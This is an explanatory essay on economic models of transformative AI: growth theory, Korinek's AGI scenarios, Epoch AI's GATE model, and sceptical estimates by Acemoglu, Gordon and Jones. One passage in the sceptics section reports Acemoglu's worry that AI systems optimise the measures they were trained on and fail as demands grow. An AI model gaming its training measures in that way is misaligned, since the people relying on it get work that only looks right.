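# The case that economists should model rapid-AGI scenarios

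## What economists are being asked to model

The economics of transformative AI is a young branch of growth and labour economics. It studies what would happen to output, wages and incomes if machines could do most or all of the work that people do now. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted as early as 1960 that machines would soon replace all human labour. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a guide for non-specialists, cites his failed forecast as a reminder that nobody can be sure of the timing. It also notes that most economists who had studied AI up to then had kept to its immediate and moderate effects.

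Korinek, Trammell and researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, want the profession to go further. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large network of American academic economists, held a conference along these lines at Stanford. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the organisers asked the speakers to "suspend disbelief". Each speaker was to assume that there are millions of AI systems that match the brightest human minds in nearly every cognitive field and are 10 to 100 times faster, and then to work out what follows for their own specialty.

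More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a public statement released in July 2026. Its first two points are that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time (Fortune, 2026). Its third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to steer it (Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

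Like the statement, the wider argument contains three claims, which people often treat as one. The timing claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work a human can do, may come soon, say within ten years. The growth claim is that AGI would greatly speed up economic growth. The modelling claim is that economists should build models and test policies for this possibility now. Evidence about AI systems bears on the timing claim, while growth theory and the record of past technologies bear on the growth claim. The modelling claim is a judgement about where to direct research effort under uncertainty.

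One can hold almost any combination of these claims. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect an explosion in AI capabilities but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. One can also accept the growth claim without the timing claim. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that if machines able to do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

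Someone who doubts both the timing claim and the growth claim can still accept the modelling claim. It requires only that the chance of rapid AGI is not negligible, that the consequences would be large, and that work done beforehand would be of some use. Bank supervisors run stress tests for recessions they do not forecast for much the same reason. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT whose own estimate of AI's effect on output is small, signed the July statement. His published comment was about redirecting AI for the benefit of workers, so we can infer little from his signature about when, or whether, he expects AGI. Within days the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and it ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. The statement's use of "may" and "could" presumably made it easier to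 sign. A person who thinks the chance of AGI is practically nil, or that today's models are too crude to guide anybody, should still reject the modelling claim.

Economists who model a rapid-AGI scenario assume that AI reaches or nears AGI within about ten years and work out the consequences. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) states that its scenarios "are not predictions" and assigns them no probabilities. Trammell and Korinek's survey gives no probabilities either. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) recommends scenarios because the timing is profoundly uncertain, and policymakers can look for measures that work reasonably well in all of them. The International Monetary Fund ran such an exercise with Korinek's research initiative in December 2025 and describes it in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*. *A Research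 Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists growth as only one of nine topics to study. The others include income distribution, decision-making power, safety risks and the transition itself.

### How broad "general" is

Economists do not all define AGI the same way. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026), a profile of Korinek, describes it as human-level capability "across the board". Trammell and Korinek's survey defines it more narrowly, as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The narrower definition leaves out physical work, so an AI could meet it and still need people or robots to lay pipes and lift patients. Trammell and Korinek define "transformative AI" by its economic effect, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Saying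 that transformative AI is near is therefore partly a claim about growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of Epoch AI, ask whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. For rich countries that would mean growth of roughly 30% a year, which economists call explosive. Growth of 5% or even 15% a year would be extraordinary, but not explosive in this sense.

### Output from capital and labour

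Nearly all the models start from a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs used. The usual inputs are labour and capital. Capital covers machines, buildings and computers, including the chips that AI runs on. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by less, because the same workers have to run twice the equipment, and economists call this diminishing returns to capital. For example, a haulage firm with ten drivers gains a good deal from its tenth truck and very little from its eleventh.

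How strong they are depends on the formula. In a common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, the exponents on the inputs equal their shares of national income. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is about 60% in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which leaves 40% for the owners of capital:

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K capital and L labour. With L fixed, doubling K raises output by only 32%.

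Suppose this economy saves and invests 25% of its output each year, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and yearly output starts at 1/3 of the capital stock. At first, investment adds 8.3% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3.3%. Output grows by only about 1.3%, so the ratio of output to capital falls a little each year. As that ratio approaches 1/5, investment only just replaces what wears out, and growth fades. Output levels off about 40% above where it started.

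Rich countries have nevertheless kept growing, and economists attribute this to technology. In practice, they measure technology as the growth that more labour or capital does not explain. RAND, the American research institute, splits growth in output per hour into better-skilled labour, more capital per worker, and this residual, called total factor productivity (TFP). TFP includes inventions and better management, but also measurement errors.

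How much growth capital can produce without labour also depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5; if they raise it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek give left and right shoes as the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input holds back output and takes a growing share of income as the other accumulates. When it is above 1, the abundant input can sustain growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek's survey puts the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economy at no more than 1.

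Task-based models show where such a number might come from and how AI would change it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace the approach to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Production consists of many tasks. People must do those that haven't been automated, while capital can do the rest. Korinek and colleagues give reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples, and in their model each task goes to whichever person or machine can do it more cheaply. Capital can therefore replace labour completely within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and the model sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5. A task that stays slow or human-only can therefore become a bottleneck, limiting total output however productive the other tasks become.

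In these models, partial automation works like an improvement in labour. In Trammell and Korinek's survey, each time automation halves the set of tasks that only people can do, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, and given plenty of capital, each worker adds more to output than before. If a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year, the economy grows at a familiar, steady rate. Aghion and colleagues interpret the last 200 years as automation of this sort. Full automation is different because capital and labour become perfect substitutes once no human-only tasks remain.

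### What changes when machines can replace labour

With perfect substitutes, more capital no longer runs short of workers, because some of the new capital does the work. Diminishing returns disappear. As machines accumulate, human labour supplies a smaller and smaller part of output, and output becomes approximately proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

The letter A stands for output per unit of capital, which used to fall as capital grew and now stays put. In a year the economy invests a fraction s of its output, adding s × A × K to the capital stock, and loses a fraction d of the stock to wear. Dividing the net addition by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is now the growth rate of output as well:

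growth = s × A − d

If the economy again saves 25% of output, loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, and produces 1/3 of a unit of output per unit of capital, it grows by 8.3% minus 5%, or about 3.3% a year. Capital initially grew at the same rate in the economy with a fixed workforce, but this time the growth continues instead of fading to zero. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, similarly find that when firms automate tasks smoothly as capital accumulates, growth continues without any technological progress, while wages stop rising.

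If output per unit of capital, A, is 1 instead of 1/3, and saving stays at 25% of output and depreciation at 5% of capital, growth is 25% minus 5%, or 20% a year. A can be read as the speed at which machines reproduce. The capital stock takes three years to produce goods worth as much as itself when A is 1/3, and one year when A is 1. Explosive growth of 30% a year would require an A of 1.4 at the same rates of saving and depreciation.

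Full automation therefore permits fast growth, but whether it happens depends on the parameters. At an output-capital ratio of 1/3, depreciation of 8.3% instead of 5% would cancel growth, a realistic possibility if the new capital is mostly equipment that ages quickly. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could also increase or decrease as interest rates rise. If engineers keep improving the machines, A rises and growth accelerates from year to year. A fixed input such as land slows growth by bringing back some diminishing returns, though Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5% and expect no hard limit from them in the foreseeable future. In most of these cases the labour share heads towards zero. Wages may rise or fall, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing total can still be a larger sum.

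### AI that does research

Machines might produce ideas as well as goods, which would raise TFP directly. In the standard model of research, more researchers mean faster technical progress, but researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and new discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, estimated that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant.

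Trammell and Korinek put the ratio of technology growth to growth in research effort at about 1/3, meaning that research effort has to grow by 3% a year to raise technology by 1% a year. The number of human researchers can't be increased at will, but automated researchers are a form of capital, and capital grows with output, so better technology feeds back into research. If better technology raises output by 1%, that pays for 1% more automated researchers, who at a ratio of 1/3 improve technology by another third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and the feedback fades out. If the ratio were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and growth would explode, even if people still did all the ordinary production. For computer chips, Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5, assuming the industry has borrowed nothing from advances elsewhere. Estimates for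 AI software are also above 1. Nobody knows which of these ratios would apply in an economy where AI does the research.

Korinek's recent work shows how much growth projections depend on their assumptions. Cole quotes him as saying that full automation of AI research might bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". But in the scenarios he wrote with Jones and others, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the most extreme case. Physical tasks still slow research in that case, and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so he and his co-authors regard their figure as a likely lower bound.

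### Growth rates as doubling times

Annual percentages hide how far apart these outcomes are. Doubling times make the differences easier to see.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | Recent growth in rich countries |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 | Within the 4–5% baseline of Moll and Imas |
| 15% | 5 years | 8 | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, reached in 2030 |
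| 30% | Under 3 years | 51 | Explosive growth |

Moll and Imas advise first deciding how much richer a country could plausibly be in 15 years, and only then converting the answer into a growth rate. Even a doubling, which sounds large, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. They add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, and a slow start means that later growth must be faster to reach the same level. If a country grew at 2% a year for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% over the next ten to double its output.

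## The case for modelling rapid AGI: Korinek, Trammell and Epoch AI

Korinek thinks economists should prepare for several futures at once instead of looking for the one right growth forecast. Trammell mainly wants better theory, because he finds the existing models unreliable. Researchers at Epoch AI have tried to connect growth models with what engineers know about chips and AI training.

### Korinek's scenarios

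Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, describes two views of the human brain. On the first, people can always move on to more complex tasks, as they have since the Industrial Revolution whenever machines took over simpler ones. On the second, the brain can handle tasks only up to a certain level of complexity. Machines could reach that level, leaving displaced workers with no harder tasks to move to.

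Since leading AI researchers disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, Korinek recommends considering several scenarios, much as investors spread their money across assets when they can't tell which will pay off. He describes three: business as usual, AGI in 20 years, and AGI in five years, which would have meant the end of 2028. He gave each a probability of more than 10%, while calling himself "highly uncertain". He defines AGI by intellectual tasks only, but in both AGI scenarios machines can eventually do all human work.

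Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh ran the three scenarios through a standard model of automation. Output grows much faster in the AGI scenarios than under business as usual. Wages rise at first in all three, but plummet once the economy comes close to AGI. Plentiful machines replacing scarce labour raise output as well as lowering wages, so there would be money to compensate workers. Korinek adds that firms may adopt AGI slowly, and that societies may prefer to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers.

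A single forecast would hide the differences between the three scenarios. Averaging a path of rising wages with one of collapsing wages gives roughly flat wages, which occur in none of the scenarios, and a pension system designed for flat wages would suit none of them. Korinek therefore asks policymakers to stress-test taxes, safety nets and financial rules against each scenario. He also suggests measures that governments can expand later, such as a very small basic income. His probabilities are his own judgement and not calculated, but the argument would still hold if they were considerably lower.

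### From AI capabilities to GDP, wages and unemployment

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company where Korinek now also works, published a more detailed exercise for the United States up to 2030. The calculation by Korinek and colleagues starts with the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. They multiply it by how often people actually use AI for those tasks, by the productivity gain each time (in logarithms), and by the labour share. The product is approximately the rise in TFP. In their "substantial" scenario AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it 40% of the time, and the gain is 0.45, or about 57%:

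0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

In the "extreme" scenario the inputs are 50%, 60% and 0.80, which more than doubles productivity on the affected work. TFP rises by 13%, but GDP rises by 32% because the capital stock also grows. When AI takes over a task, the wages firms used to pay for it go to the owners of capital. Higher returns attract investment, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

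The effect on workers depends on further assumptions. AI replaces the worker in half of its uses in the "modest" scenario and in 90% of them in the extreme one. In the modest scenario one new human task appears for every two that AI automates, and in the extreme one none do. Cognitive workers, meaning managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, make up 62% of employment. Those who lose their jobs have to search for work elsewhere, and the search takes longest in the extreme scenario. These are the results for the start of 2030:

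| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

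Suppose GDP in 2030 would be 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario GDP is 132, and workers receive 45.2% of it, which is still about 60. The owners of capital receive about 73, so they get almost all of the gain. Workers as a group are no worse off, but cognitive workers lose 31% of their pay, or about 12 on this scale, while workers in other jobs gain nearly as much. Compensating cognitive workers would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, its pension and health programmes for older people. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change.

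The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) finds this too pessimistic in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. He points out that a retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting. Governments could also shift taxes from labour to consumption, which would relieve workers without new spending. He concedes that retirement and new entry would do little by 2030, so his objection is stronger over ten years than over the period in the paper.

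Total labour income hardly changes partly because of an assumption about how easily the economy adds capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, GDP rises by 21%, the labour share falls to 41%, and workers receive 50 instead of 60. If investors supply any amount at today's return, workers receive about 70. The same AI can therefore leave workers about a sixth poorer or a sixth richer. The results also depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, cognitive pay falls by 42% and few cognitive workers are unemployed if wages are fully flexible, while pay holds up and 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed if wages are very rigid.

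Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. In their extreme scenario that share reaches 30% by the start of 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Even then the economy has not reached AGI, because people still do half of today's cognitive work and robots make no sudden advances, so economists need a different model to study what happens when machines can do everything. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophic risks. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, adds political obstacles to this list, such as opposition to data centres.

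This one offers a way to turn a vague disagreement into a disagreement about a few measurable quantities. The scenarios stay close together until 2027 and then separate. Korinek told Brown that "the next year or two" would show how rapidly capabilities, adoption and productivity gains increase. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about these quantities. The median result implied by the respondents' answers is that GDP in 2030 will be 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario.

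### Trammell's case for more theory

In a survey of growth models published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if machines take over production, research, or both. Automating production alone raises growth sharply in nearly every model, because machines can then build more machines without needing more workers. Growth still rises sharply when land is scarce. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. Before automation, capital receives 33% of income and the economy grows by about 1.5% a year in the long run, since extra output pays for extra capital. With full automation and a land share of 5%, capital's share rises to 95% and growth to 20% a year (1% divided by 0.05).

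Automating research alone has a less dramatic effect. Trammell and Korinek usually set technology growth at a third of the growth in research effort. At that ratio, automating research raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. There could still be a burst of progress first. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The burst might last long enough for these virtual researchers to invent the machines that automate production.

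Other models surveyed by Trammell and Korinek include further limits on growth. Some experiments must be done in sequence, however many researchers are available. Firms invest in inventions because they expect a temporary monopoly, and the investment doesn't pay if a rival will overtake them within weeks.

Robots can raise or lower wages. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If robots have different strengths from people, total wages rise, although the workers who most resemble the robots may lose. If robots are exact substitutes for people, adding more robots doesn't change wages. Wages can fall if robots become so productive that investors buy them instead of equipment for human workers, or if growing numbers of machines compete with people for scarce land.

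Trammell builds these models but has doubts about them. He told Epoch AI in an interview that the biggest problem with economists' work on AI and explosive growth is that "not enough people are thinking about it at all". Most of those who do have used Charles Jones's model of research. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios. In his model, adding researchers speeds up progress without limit. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because there is a limit to what any number of engineers can improve on an assembly line in five minutes. The model may therefore be too optimistic.

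It may also be too pessimistic. People work inefficiently in large teams because they share knowledge slowly, and a single AI system several times larger might not have that problem. A bottleneck that modellers have overlooked could stop growth once AI removes the others, but it could also be one that has always slowed growth and that AI might soon loosen.

Trammell still sees a use for theory, though he learns less from it than he used to. He calls it "primarily a destructive project", useful mainly for finding cases in which a plausible intuition fails, which empirical researchers can then check. One of his cases is an economy that automates everything while measured GDP grows slowly. This can happen because goods that have become very cheap count for little in GDP, and spending moves to new products that are still hard to make. He doesn't expect this to keep growth near today's rate indefinitely,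 but officials who watched only GDP could miss a transformation for a while.

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus searched macroeconomic statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion and found none. Trammell has since updated the exercise, and the indicators were still flat. He also traced spending on particular goods back through their supply chains. If machines were close to making chips without people, nearly all the money spent on chips would end up with the owners of capital, but the figure is about half, as it has long been. This is good evidence that no takeoff in physical production was under way. It is weak evidence against a takeoff that begins in software, since Trammell and Korinek expect that kind to give hardly any warning in economic statistics. The expected lack of warning is a reason to do the modelling beforehand, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test.

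Trammell thinks explosive growth is more likely than not within the next 50 years. A rapid-AGI scenario spans only ten years, so his estimate supports the claim about growth more than the claim about timing.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it would be unwarranted. Epoch AI then built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model to trace how computer chips affect GDP.

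GATE models a feedback loop. Investors put part of the economy's output into chips and AI research. With more computing power and better software, developers can train AI that does a larger share of tasks, and firms can run more copies of it. Output then rises, leaving more to invest. Expanding too quickly is costly, which limits the loop's speed.

In GATE, automating about 30% of tasks can be enough for growth above 20% a year. A simpler task-based model suggests why. When machines take over 30% of the work that people do, the whole workforce can concentrate on the other 70%. With plenty of capital, and the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks that Korinek and colleagues use, potential output roughly doubles (it is multiplied by 1/0.7²). If the change takes four years, the economy grows by almost 20% a year. If it takes 20 years, growth from this source is under 4% a year, so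 the speed of automation matters about as much as its extent. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also has AI doing 30% of the work by 2030, and growth there reaches 15%.

The weakest part of GATE is how it determines this speed. It assumes that with some known amount of computing power AI could automate everything, and interpolates between that point and today. Trammell said in an interview that the interpolation "just seems totally made up", and his interviewer, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, largely agreed. Trammell, who also doubts that work divides neatly into tasks, would rather extrapolate from records of what AI has automated, as these accumulate. GATE also belongs to the family of models in which a shortage of research inputs holds back technology, so it leaves out the way a firm's fear of being overtaken by rivals can slow innovation. Economists can use GATE to work out how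 much growth a given pace of automation would bring, but it is poor evidence about when the automation will happen.

### When automated AI research would be enough

If research is automated but people still do the ordinary work, growth can explode even when the ratio of technology growth to growth in research effort is somewhat below 1, because some of the extra output is also invested in ordinary capital. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a capital share of 40%, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67%, so the ratio only has to exceed 0.6.

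The usual estimate of the ratio for the whole economy is 1/3, well below the threshold. Trammell and Korinek also cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average researcher ability declined as the profession grew. Correcting for this decline raises the ratio to about 3/5, which is the threshold. The correction matters because an AI company can run any number of copies of its best model.

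Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek extend this condition in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025). In their model, better chips and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers, who then improve chips and software further. Neither loop has to be strong enough to cause a growth explosion by itself, because each strengthens the other.

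All this assumes that AI can do the research. In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek wrote that AI was starting to contribute to research. GATE and the *AI 2027* scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues both suggest that research could be almost fully automated within several years, but Trammell and Korinek call some elements of these models speculative. Virtual researchers might also be limited by knowledge as well as computing power. If much of what they need to know comes from people learning by doing in the ordinary economy, even a huge number of them would have to wait for that learning to happen.

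### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and the economist Tom Cunningham organised the July 2026 statement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The statement is a few sentences long and contains no growth rate or probability. It lists large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. It ends with a call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

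This goes further than the modelling claim because it favours a particular kind of technology. Korinek's own work gives some reason for doubt. He and Trammell conclude in their survey that keeping technology permanently favourable to labour would probably be very inefficient, and therefore very difficult. Steering might still help during a transition of some years or decades.

The Decoder reported that the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke signed, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios also lists former policymakers such as Jason Furman, Gita Gopinath and Gina Raimondo, and the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. Korinek told Fortune that "we are driving in the fog", an expression of uncertainty that suits his argument for scenarios better than a forecast would. Other signatories had more definite expectations. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026),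 in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, a large disruption that would not require anything close to AGI.

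## The sceptics: Acemoglu, Gordon and the bottleneck argument

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises TFP by 13% by 2030. Daron Acemoglu uses almost the same multiplication and gets less than 1% over ten years. Nearly all of the difference comes from their inputs.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by that part's share of GDP times the saving. If haulage makes up 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. The rule is accurate only for small changes, because large ones alter the shares.

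Acemoglu therefore needs two numbers, the share of tasks affected and the average cost saving. For the share of tasks, he starts from *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of which tasks language models could speed up. It implies that about 20% of GDP is exposed to AI. Another study, on computer vision, found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. For the cost saving, he averages the results of two experiments, in which AI made customer service staff 14% more productive and professionals doing writing tasks 40% more productive. The average is 27%, and since labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4%.

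0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

This adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers the total to less than 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success from which an AI could learn.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. They take 60% of tasks as exposed, from a study that looked at human abilities instead of tasks. They expect AI to be profitable in half of those, because computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. They raise the labour saving to 40% by including an experiment with programmers, and they set labour's share at 57%:

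0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8%

This comes to 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's result. Exposure is three times as high as in his estimate, profitability about twice as high and the saving one and a half times as large, so no single input explains the gap. Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. Even growth at the top of that range would be far from explosive, though it would make for a good decade for productivity. They leave out any effect of AI on research, which could raise the figure, and the market power of the big technology firms, which could lower it.

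Acemoglu's inputs are also old by the standards of the field. Both experiments date from 2023 and tested chatbots from that time or earlier. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

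A score on self-contained digital projects is a stronger reason to raise Acemoglu's figures for exposure and savings than to raise the 23%, which depends on what AI costs and how firms use it. If exposure and savings rise to Aghion and Bunel's values and the 23% stays the same, the formula gives about 3% over ten years, which is almost five times Acemoglu's estimate but still small.

In this framework, a huge gain requires AI to take over most of the economy's tasks, which means something close to AGI. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks at no cost, TFP would rise by only about 4.6%. He also doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions on AI, and the economist Joshua Gans answered each one. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", systems that optimise the measures they were trained on and become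 more likely to fail as people demand more of them. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. He also objects to Acemoglu's remedy of keeping AI within safe domains, because it would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. Confining AI this way would presumably slow its adoption, and therefore growth.

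Acemoglu agrees that AI could be transformative, and argues that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction. This fits with his signing "We Must Act Now" despite his low estimate.

### Why counting tasks can mislead

Trammell has a different objection, which applies to high estimates as much as to low ones. He told Epoch AI that he learned it from Pamela Mishkin, a co-author of the exposure study that Acemoglu used. Her two tasks were to explain the limits of task-based models to Trammell in an email and then to discuss them on a video call. A language model might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, which would have taken longer than writing the email herself.

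Nothing would change until AI could also handle the call, and then her whole job could be automated at once. Counting tasks would wrongly suggest that half of her job was already automated and that her output could double. Trammell formalises this idea in *Workflows and Automation*. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

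Estimates based on task counts can therefore show gains arriving too early and too smoothly. Acemoglu's figure might be too high for the next few years and much too low after that. For the same reason, weak productivity statistics today are poor evidence about what will happen once AI can do whole jobs.

### Gordon and the productivity record

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues from history. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he describes the century after 1870 as exceptional because electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed almost every part of daily life, which could happen only once. American TFP grew by almost 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, and by roughly a third of that afterwards. Computers and the internet revived growth, but only until about 2004. Gordon argues that the revival ended because they transformed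 communication, entertainment and office work but left much of the rest of the economy as it was. He expected AI and robots to replace workers gradually, as earlier machines had.

Gordon has a public bet on this with Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers of the July 2026 statement. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm business was 2.1% higher than a year before. That is above 1.8%, but the bet depends on the ten-year average, and three years remain. Growth of 1.8% a year makes an hour of work about 20% more productive over a decade, so Brynjolfsson could win comfortably without any growth explosion.

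The historical record can be read in other ways. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Factories had arranged their machines along a central shaft, and the gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor. If AI follows the same course, we should expect a long flat period before productivity rises. Aghion and Bunel estimate that a wave like electricity would temporarily raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points, and one like the digital boom of the late 1990s by 0.8 points.

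Charles Jones, whose model of research underlies much of the work on explosive growth, emphasises that average American income has grown steadily, by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), summarising his work, recounts that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might be the next to do so. Unlike Gordon, he expects AI to be more transformative than any other technology of our lifetimes, but he thinks bottlenecks will make the change slow.

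### Weak links

Jones calls bottlenecks weak links. In his standard example, a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly everything else worked. Suppose a product goes through ten tasks, each taking an hour, and AI makes five of them instant. The product now takes five hours instead of ten, so output doubles, and no further improvement in those five tasks can help. If AI makes nine tasks instant, output rises tenfold. The standard formula gives exactly these results when tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/2.

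The calculation so far assumes that the workers from the instant tasks stand idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain is much larger. When half of the tasks are instant, each remaining task has twice the staff and takes half an hour, so the product takes two and a half hours and output is four times as high. The table also gives the results for an elasticity of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter.

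| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output, workers stay put (elasticity 0.5) | Output, workers move (elasticity 0.5) | Output, workers stay put (elasticity 0.3) | Output, workers move (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes from the last few tasks, so expecting AI to do 99% of all work rather than 90% can lead to a very different picture of the economy. For the same reason, it matters a great deal whether workers can move from automated jobs to the remaining ones, for example whether an accountant can become an electrician.

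Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. One piece of evidence for a low value is that studies of capital and labour mostly find elasticities below 1, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. Another is that the amount firms pay for the use of computers rose to 4.3% of the business sector's output in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3%. One would expect this share to fall as computing power grew enormously if tasks are poor substitutes.

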